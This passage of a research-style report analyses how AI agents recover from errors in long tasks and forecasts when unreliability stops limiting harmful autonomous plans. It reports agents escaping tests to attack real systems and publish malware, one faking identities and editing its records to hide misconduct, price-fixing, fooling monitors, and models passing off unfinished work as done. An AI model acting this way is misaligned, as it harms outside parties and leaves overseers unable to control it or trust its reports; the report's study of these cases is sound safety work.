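That is a rising hazard, but these models had little opportunity to recover. They received no feedback while working, whereas an agent writing software can run a test and see an error message. Hou and colleagues also scored only complete answers, so they could not tell when a model had gone wrong.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored each step of a long task. Qwen3-8B, a small model, processed 400 records one at a time with its thinking mode turned off. For each record, it had to update a counter, copy a code and add two numbers, or report that it had seen the code before. Its hazard of errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. Its errors in copying and adding showed no clear rise, and it made no counter errors in 8,000 steps. A single hazard rate for the whole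 run would have hidden these differences.

The rise also had to do with how far back the model had to remember. Repeats from 150 or 300 records earlier could occur only late in the run, and the model often missed them. It missed repeats from 5 or 40 records earlier no more often in the second half than in the first. But it also mistook new codes for old ones 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first.

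A model can have a low hazard even if it cannot recover from errors without help, as the counter results show. The model had never made a mistake with the counter on its own. In a follow-up experiment, Serval changed one of the model's earlier replies so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When Serval gave the correct count before each new record, the model returned to it in every run, usually after one step.

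Reasoning models may behave differently, since Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in thinking mode. However, none of these tests involved an agent working in an environment it could change.

Zhao proposes an experiment that could settle the question. Agents would attempt the same task at several lengths, with each shorter version forming the start of the longer ones, and would repeat every version many times. If an agent completes the one-hour version of a programming project 80% of the time, it should complete the eight-hour version about 17% of the time under a constant hazard, or about 46% under a Weibull hazard with a shape of 0.6. Fifty runs would usually be enough to distinguish these predictions for one project, but a general conclusion would require many projects.

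Even if the hazard fell within the same project, the reason might only be that the later parts were easier. To test recovery itself, researchers would also have to plant errors, as Zhao suggests. They could introduce the same wrong setting after one hour in some runs and after six hours in others, making it equally easy to undo at both points. If agents repaired it more often after six hours, that would be direct evidence that they recover better late in a task.

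## Long runs observed in tests, deployment and incidents

Until someone plants the same error at several points in a long task, the closest substitute is records of past long runs. These records describe in detail how an agent reacted to its mistakes, but they seldom show how often agents react that way. The useful questions about each run are whether mistakes stopped the agent, whether it recovered, and what goal the recovery served.

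### A simulated vending business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents on a long job made up of easy tasks. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee, while a second agent stands in for the person who fills the machine and collects the cash. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and each model had five runs.

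Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with cash and stock worth $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the job, but in its worst run it sold nothing. On average, every model stopped making sales before its runs ended.

Most of the failures began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in the supplier's email. It told its helper to restock the machine, and the helper reported an error because the delivery came later in the day. The agent only had to wait or check again, but it usually looked for a larger explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then sent daily threats of legal action, shortening the deadline from 30 days to one second.

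In one run, Sonnet failed to restock, decided that the business had collapsed, and declared it closed. The $2 fee kept leaving its account, which was good evidence that the business was still open, but Sonnet treated the charges as theft and tried to report them to the FBI. It then replied to every prompt to continue by saying that the business no longer existed.

Recoveries were rare, but Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered in one run. It announced early on that the business had failed, then did almost nothing useful for hundreds of messages. Eventually it noticed that a delivery email it had already seen was dated after its failed attempt to restock, so it tried again and made some sales. It had lacked a reason to compare the two dates, not the evidence itself. More memory might not have helped, since GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it more.

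Later models have done much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Claude Opus 5 finished a competition between agents with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This average and the earlier one don't give a rate of improvement, because the simulations differ and the earlier score included unsold stock. But an agent that closed its business after a few weeks could not have earned so much, which suggests that such breakdowns have become rarer. Like a time horizon, the balance doesn't show whether Opus 5 made fewer mistakes or repaired more of them. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a larger test of the same kind, criticises final scores on similar grounds.

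Success in a simulation may not carry over to a real shop. Futurism described an earlier experiment in which an agent ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices, starting with $1,000. The agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

More capable agents have also used their persistence in ways an owner might not welcome. In the competition, the agents began to coordinate prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon undercut it. In another business test, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing after calling it unethical.

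### Attacks on computer networks

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and judged it to be sponsored by the Chinese state. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the agent carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

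Claude often overstated what it had found in this campaign and sometimes made results up. It claimed to have login details that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. These mistakes did not stop the campaign, but the attackers had to stay involved to check Claude's results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

How long the obstacle lasts probably depends on how easily an agent can check its own claims. An agent that tries login details before reporting them will catch any that don't work. It will find it harder to check whether a stolen document matters, because no error message follows a wrong judgment.

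The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures how far agents get without such help in a simulated 32-step network attack. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. The institute reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and in May that a newer version did so in 6 of 10.

If every step carried the same independent risk, those success rates would imply a 3.7% chance of an unrepaired error at each step for the earlier version and 1.6% for the later one. With only ten runs each, the difference could easily be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger that, by the spring of 2026, an agent could sometimes complete 32 dependent steps with nobody checking its claims along the way, though it did so only on a practice network.

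Attackers seem to have begun using agents that adapt in this way. Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, reports that security researchers described an attack on Taiwanese government systems in July 2026 as "near-autonomous" and said its agents changed tactics when they met obstacles. Taiwan's authorities said they had dealt with the attack successfully.

### Tests that reached real systems

Also in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution". METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation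 was scoring them.

When agents can read one another's notes, a method that gets one agent past an obstacle can also help the others, so their attempts are not independent. This could make a group more persistent than any of its members.

The Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to review its own tests. It found four incidents and published a detailed analysis in September. All four occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Each run contained roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

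| Model | What blocked it | What it did next | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It could not get an account that its plan required | It kept trying for about 1,300 actions, then published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed | The session timed out while it was preparing another attempt |
| Internal research model | The practice machine shut down on schedule | It mistook neighbouring systems for targets and broke into one | It recognised a real company and stopped |
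| Claude Opus 4.7 | It had not found the hidden text after about 1,800 actions | It attacked a real company with almost the same name as its target, and copied and altered user records | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Its own mistake made the practice machine unreachable | It tried to give up, failed, and broke into an outside system | It used up its token budget |

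The agents in the vending test failed to recover when a delivery was a few hours late. These four faced much worse obstacles and mostly kept working towards the goal of the exercise, without any sign of pursuing another. This is the case in which recovery helps an agent do its assigned task and also makes harm more likely.

Only the research model chose to stop the harmful activity, and that may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the same point, the model backed off within 10 actions in 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every 10 actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. But if it tended to make the same decision every time, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

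The Opus 4.6 run went wrong in a different way. The model detected that it had broken its practice machine and that the task had become impossible. It responded correctly to an error it could not repair, using a command that should have ended the exercise. The command failed because of an error in the harness, and the model could not stop even though it tried seven more times.

The option to quit might also have prevented the research model's attack. Anthropic replayed that run with an added instruction that the model could end the task, without penalty, if its environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. When replays started later, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within 10 turns in only 40% of them. An agent that persists through everything may do so because it has no acceptable way to fail,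 which developers can fix with little effort.

A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute involved more deliberate evasion. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how an agent running Mythos 5 invented online identities and pressed a volunteer on a real software project to approve malicious code. The volunteer refused. When challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered coming back under another name.

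When a person challenges an agent, its concealment has failed, and this agent tried to recover. It did not succeed, and the institute noticed the unusual network traffic, so the case is weak evidence that agents can recover from exposure, though better evidence that they may try.

### How far the incidents generalise

All of these models were doing hacking exercises, and Anthropic and the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit such work. Anthropic found that its current classifiers, which screen for dangerous activity, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Stokel-Walker that an AI system hacks when asked to.

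The test setups were also faulty. In Anthropic's incidents, the prompts wrongly ruled out internet access and did not specify which systems the model could attack. Some of the institute's prompts also contained errors, but in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* (2026) argues that the common factor was poor control over the environments where companies test models without safeguards. That explains how the agents reached real systems, but not why they continued after seeing signs that the systems were real.

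We know about these runs because they were striking. Anthropic first found three incidents among 141,006 runs, and a later scan of about 481 million transcripts found only the same four of that severity. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because few of those transcripts can have combined open internet access, an offensive task and a serious obstacle. The institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, and 10 of its 122 runs contained actions outside the intended limits. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions.

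Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, and some cases may have gone unnoticed. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson that Anthropic found the breaches because it started looking for them (*Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, 2026).

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) also describes cases from the company's internal use. In some, Claude worked around restrictions on data or limits in its own tools. In another kind, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe and says they had minimal effects. They suggest that getting around an obstacle without permission also happens outside hacking exercises.

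### Clearing obstacles while keeping a false belief

Mythos 5 is the clearest case of an agent that handled technical setbacks well but misjudged its own situation. It repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation. When security companies' systems installed its malicious software, it treated those systems as scripted characters in the exercise.

An agent learns about a technical obstacle when something it tries fails, but a false belief about its situation may never cause a failure. The software that Mythos 5 published would install the same way on a real machine as on a simulated one, so its success gave the model no evidence against its belief that everything was a simulation. That belief is also hard to dislodge because an agent can always treat a convincing detail as evidence that the simulation is a good one.

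The model could recognise the evidence. When Anthropic showed each result from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the history, the copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly did so in about 1% of cases. The gap was smaller for the research model, which classified 31% of the evidence as real while deliberating, compared with 66% for a fresh copy.

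Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 run at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in almost 90% of answers soon after committing to its plan, but almost never by the time it published the software. The harness compressed the run's history twice to save space. Acknowledgements fell close to zero after the first compression and rose to about 40% after the second. Shortening an agent's history may therefore weaken a mistaken belief or entrench it, presumably depending on what the summary preserves.

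The wrong belief was only part of the problem. At one decision point, Anthropic added evidence that the system was real, and the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. Only a direct statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from taking its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

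Opus 4.7 made a different mistake: it recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. Further proof that the company was real therefore made almost no difference, and the model kept interacting with the company's system in about two-thirds of replays. A notice on the system forbidding access cut this to about 23%, most of it harmless browsing, and an explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero. In the original run and nearly all replays, the model never considered who had given permission, though whenever researchers asked, it acknowledged that nobody had.

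These results make it hard to say what a model "believed". In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks to a sincere mistake about the simulation. By September, it thought the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed the task to continue, and regretted drawing strong conclusions from what the models wrote. Its attempts to read the models' internal states gave only weak hints that Mythos 5 had unspoken doubts.

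The bias can also mislead monitors meant to catch it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the messages, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

### A reminder and three more turns

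Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 kept going mainly because it had already been going. To test this, the researchers returned to points just before harmful actions and inserted a message telling the model to touch only the systems named in the task. They varied how many of the model's turns came between the message and the next action.

The model never stopped in replays without the message. When the message was included, the model stopped in 90% of replays with no turns in between, 55% with one, 45% with two and 40% with three. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and reports the same pattern in the other two incidents it examined closely.

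The model is unlikely to have forgotten an instruction from only three turns earlier, so its own recent activity seems to have outweighed the instruction. This resembles self-conditioning, but self-conditioning disappeared when models reasoned before each reply, and Mythos 5 was reasoning throughout, so the two effects may have different causes.

The decline may have another explanation. If the turns after the reminder came from the original run, the edited transcript showed a model that had already read the instruction and carried on regardless. The model might have continued that pattern, or inferred that the limit didn't apply to what it was doing. Anthropic acknowledges that harmful behaviour already in a transcript can affect its replays. Researchers could separate these explanations by filling the gap with harmless turns, or with turns in which the model follows the instruction.

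The 40% figure would also poorly predict how the same reminder would work in a live run, where the model could respond immediately. If it behaved as in the replays, it would stop before the third turn 90% of the time. The 40% figure is more relevant to the remaining 10%, and perhaps to limits that an agent reads at the beginning of a task and has to respect hours later.

Developers could have the harness restate the relevant limits just before any action with outside effects. This would take little effort, but the harness would have to identify those actions correctly, and someone would have to write down the limits, which nobody had done for these exercises. Nobody has shown that the hundredth reminder in a run would work as well as the first. A person who wanted the harmful result could also leave the reminders out.

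### Teaching models to accept failure

Newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the incidents. In exercises that a model could complete only by going outside its limits, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In other software tasks, Mythos 5 tried to leave its test environment in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

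Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 also took severely harmful actions in only about a fifth of runs of the first exercise, so this isn't a steady improvement over generations. Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier. Anthropic is also cautious about the rates, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the new models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

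A training choice may partly explain this. Anthropic built some tasks with a genuine blocker and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure and did not try to get around the blocker. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. It released the version trained without them because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made models lazy. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a midpoint with more tasks of this general kind, and the resulting model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

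Developers can therefore train a model to persist less when it meets a legitimate limit. But the same persistence makes an agent useful when the obstacle is only a bug, so the model has to learn to tell legitimate limits from bugs.

Training can also make a model more willing to attack. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in a simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight released models did. The exploits were deliberately simple, so the difference came from the variant's willingness to attack rather than its skill.

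### Sloppy and oversold work

Current models don't always persist like the agents in these incidents. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, described giving Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 large projects whose results were hard to check. The models often skipped the difficult parts, stopped early and reported that they had finished.

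In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled simultaneous tasks. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. The model presented the incomplete change as a deliberate choice to keep the old versions available. In another case, an agent ran a script to set up new machines, saw errors showing that the script had failed, and still reported that the job was done.

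Mistakes did keep these agents from finishing the work, but the agents hid the failure instead of repairing it. Having a second copy of the model review the work helped only partly. The first agent's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that the agent had succeeded, occasionally even when the reviewer's instructions described the exact kind of cheating to look for. Such misreporting would also be a serious weakness in a long harmful plan, because an agent that misreports step 12 misleads the agent carrying out step 13.

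Still, the agents could often recognise these problems when asked. When Greenblatt asked an agent whether it had completed all of its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. Opus 4.7 gave up its claim to be authorised just as readily when someone questioned it. In both cases the model did not check its conduct until asked, but a harness can prompt it to do so. Greenblatt built one with checklists, separate reviewers and fresh agents to finish missing work. It mostly solved the problem of unfinished tasks, but it slowed the work and added clutter, and the reviewers still got fooled.

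His account is based mostly on his own experience, along with what others told him. He said that his projects were unusually hard and likely to bring out such behaviour, and that people working closely with a model on ordinary programming would see much less of it. His work also changed around when Opus 4.6 came out, so he couldn't compare the two models cleanly. He estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. He expected similar behaviour to persist in work that even experts find hard to judge.

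The difference between Greenblatt's agents and those in the incidents may come from how easily each could fake success. Greenblatt suspects that training has rewarded models for appearing to succeed at tasks that are hard to grade. An agent can pass off a half-finished software project as complete, but success in a capture-the-flag exercise is easy to check because the agent has to produce a hidden piece of text. If this explanation is right, unreliability offers the least protection against harmful tasks with a clear test of success, such as breaking into a computer system. It offers more against plans that depend on judgement, where an agent could go wrong early and still report steady progress to the end.

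## How soon the margin could disappear

Putting a date on the loss of the safety margin takes three inputs: the length of the harmful task, the success rate that makes it dangerous, and the rate of progress. Let $L$ be the time a skilled person would need for the task, $H_s$ the longest task that agents now complete with the dangerous success rate $s$, and $D$ the time in which that length doubles. The wait is then

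$$D \times \log_2\frac{L}{H_s}.$$

The rate of progress is the only quantity here that researchers have measured with any accuracy. $L$ is a guess, because nobody has timed a skilled team carrying out a catastrophe. The dangerous success rate depends on what happens after a failure. A thief who can retry freely may need only a 10% success rate, while an agent that would lose its access after one mistake might need close to 99%.

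### METR's series

METR's time horizons are the longest record of progress. The table gives 50% horizons for five models. The first four come from METR's January revision (METR, 2026), and the last comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
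| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. When METR added that model to its chart in May 2026, it added a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable. METR needs both tasks that an agent completes and tasks that it fails to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and the newest models can do nearly every task in METR's collection. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and most of those lengths are estimates.

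The 80% horizon is shorter, so METR has more tasks to measure it with. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at 4 hours for Mythos Preview. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that the best figure in the summer of 2025 was 25 minutes, for GPT-5. One reader thought this was strong evidence against a forecast of 4 hours by the end of that year, because it would take an eightfold jump within months. If Naam's figure is right, agents reached 4 hours early in 2026. METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so they are not strictly comparable.

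METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on the starting date. It is 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives METR's figure since late 2024 as 4.2 months.

The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with METR's earlier set of tasks and 89 days with the newer set. The newer set makes growth look faster because it lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones.

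Some of the recent growth may also have come from horizons below 30 minutes, where Fithian found that gains were easier. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, was still in that range, with a horizon of about 6 minutes. But horizons have kept growing quickly past 30 minutes. They rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 in nine months, which is 2.4 doublings at about 3.7 months each. Four months therefore seems a reasonable middle value for the doubling time, between 89 days and seven months.

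### Extending the trend

Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful plan would take a skilled person 40 hours (a working week) or 160 hours (a working month). The table starts in May 2026, with horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and 4 hours at 80%.

| Task and success rate | Doublings needed | 89 days each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% | 1.3 | September 2026 | October 2026 | February 2027 |
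| 40 hours at 80% | 3.3 | early 2027 | mid-2027 | spring 2028 |
| 160 hours at 50% | 3.3 | early 2027 | mid-2027 | spring 2028 |
| 160 hours at 80% | 5.3 | late summer 2027 | early 2028 | mid-2029 |

The dates are extrapolated from a trend, assuming that growth continues at a single rate and that a harmful plan is as hard for an agent as METR's tasks of the same length. Small errors in the starting point matter little. An 80% horizon of 3 hours instead of 4 would delay the dates by less than two months at the middle growth rate and by three months at the slowest.

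The earliest dates have already passed. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Nobody has measured a 40-hour horizon, and Todd's figure is another extrapolation, based on Anthropic's internal index of its models' abilities.

A plan that allows only one attempt needs a much higher success rate, and it is very uncertain when agents could reach it. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. At 99%, the two curves that Ord compared give horizons that differ by a factor of about 20, or 4.3 doublings. The choice of curve alone therefore moves the date by about 17 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and by about 30 months if it doubles every seven.

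METR's tasks are also more forgiving than most harmful plans would be. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes limits that METR acknowledged: software can score every task, no other agents take part, and very few tasks penalize mistakes or require the agent to ration a scarce resource. An agent facing a defender in a real network could therefore have a far shorter time horizon than it has on METR's tasks, even with the same technical skill.

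### Slower progress on real research

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents complete their researchers' actual assignments, and the results are much less impressive than benchmark results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight.

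These figures show fast progress on one measure and slow progress on another. A log-logistic curve, the kind METR uses, can be drawn through each month's pair of results, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Agents became much better at long tasks they had nearly always failed, but they still failed many short ones.

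Two points are too few to determine a curve, and 16 minutes is far outside the range of the data. But Naam gets the same 16 minutes from OpenAI's fuller results, after adjusting for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. He estimates Google's figure at about 9 minutes, and calculates that extrapolating METR's chart gives an 80% horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict. This fits Rabanser and colleagues' finding that accuracy on benchmarks improved over two years but consistency between runs hardly did.

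Part of the 33-fold gap comes from measuring task length by the working time of different groups of people. METR times people who are skilled but new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If experts were ten times faster, agents would be only about three times worse at real research than the benchmark suggests.

The remaining gap still affects the date. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the length of task that agents complete with 80% success would have to double 7.2 times to reach 40 hours. Agents would get there in early 2029 if each doubling took four months, and around the end of 2030 if each took seven. If the 80% horizon grew only as fast as it did between the two curves above, they would need more than a decade.

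Other tests point to the same weakness in work that software can't easily score. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's latest evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

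In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. Epoch AI had earlier found that the recent acceleration in AI was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can train on the results.

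The right horizon for a harmful plan depends on what the plan involves. A break-in has a clear test of success, like the benchmark tasks, while running a long deception or choosing which research to sabotage is more like the assignments at OpenAI. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work the agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

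### The cost of long runs

Long runs can also be too expensive to repeat many times. METR has proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent is the better value only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run and estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Two made no real progress, and the best improved the speed by about 1.5%.

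By this measure, anyone who can hire a specialist has little reason to pay for a very long run. But a criminal usually can't openly hire one for a harmful job, so an agent may be the only help available, even if it is expensive. An attacker who needed 20 attempts at $10,000 each would spend $200,000, which a state could easily afford but most individuals could not. Cost therefore preserves some of the safety margin against poor attackers after the margin against rich ones has disappeared.

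Cost is a weak barrier within AI companies, where an agent with an unintended goal would be running at the company's expense. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October 2026 at list prices, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile the figure was $23,000, more than double the previous month's. These sums cover many separate runs, but they show that a company will pay a great deal for agents it finds useful.

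### Faster progress in hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking tasks that agents can complete by themselves. Its results need less interpretation than METR's because it tests the skills an attacker would use. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that by February 2026, AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. A tenfold increase would take about 27 months at the first rate and 16 at the second, so the revision three months later shortened the projected time by almost a year.

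Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either rate predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether these results mark the start of a faster trend. Both models also did well on longer simulated attacks. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network attack in most of its runs and was the first model to finish a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

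Forecasters who know METR's data well have also been too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that these predictions already seemed much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours with ten months of the year left. She didn't treat the 12-hour figure as exact, for the same reasons that METR distrusts its longest horizon estimates.

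AI may now be speeding up its own development, which would keep shortening the doubling time. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up.

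Even a modest acceleration would bring the date forward. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, agents would reach 80% success on 160-hour tasks in autumn 2027 instead of early 2028.

Some forecasts concern much larger changes than agents finishing month-long tasks. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post by thezvi, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the researcher Paul Christiano both updated their forecasts after METR's study. Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Thezvi puts the chance of superintelligence that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half, and thinks some people are overreacting. If these forecasts are right, the protection that unreliability provides will disappear before most of the dates in the table.

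### Longer horizons without better recovery

None of these trends measures error recovery alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Under the recovery formula, making fewer errors lengthens an agent's horizon even if the agent repairs the same share of them.

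Knowledge also lengthens horizons by reducing the number of steps a task takes. METR explains that agents are often several times faster than people because they take fewer actions. They can write a program in one go and have less to look up. A model that knows a software library by heart might finish in 20 steps what another model does in 60, which would give it a third as many chances to go wrong.

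The software around the model also affects its estimated horizon. When METR moved its tests from one evaluation system to another, GPT-4o's estimated horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Most of these differences could be due to chance, but METR found that GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates on the old system.

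Duan and colleagues compared two Claude models on desktop tasks. A rough estimate from their results is that better recovery accounts for about 42% of the fall in unrepaired errors between the two models, measured on a logarithmic scale. On METR's earlier tasks, the time horizon for the same two models rose from 56 to 122 minutes.

If better recovery accounted for the same share of horizon growth in general, and recovery stopped improving while everything else continued to improve, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about seven months. This is only an illustration, because it applies results from one pair of models on desktop tasks to a different kind of work. But it suggests that agents could outgrow the margin without getting better at recovering from errors, though it would take roughly as long as in the slowest column of the table.

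### All at once or task by task

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argued that agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps. Later results suggest that the obstacles are more varied, so better recovery might make some kinds of long tasks feasible sooner than others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

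METR's curves make the change from failure to success look smoother than it probably is for any one task. With an 80% horizon of 4 hours and a 50% horizon of 16, a log-logistic curve gives a 20% horizon of 64 hours. Raising the average success rate at a given task length from 20% to 80% would take four doublings, or 16 months at the middle rate. During that time, agents could go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding at many individual tasks within one or two model releases.

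The differences between kinds of work are larger still. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. The horizon for visual computer use was 40 to 100 times shorter than the one for software. That gap equals about two years of progress if horizons double every four months, and three to four years if they double every seven. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

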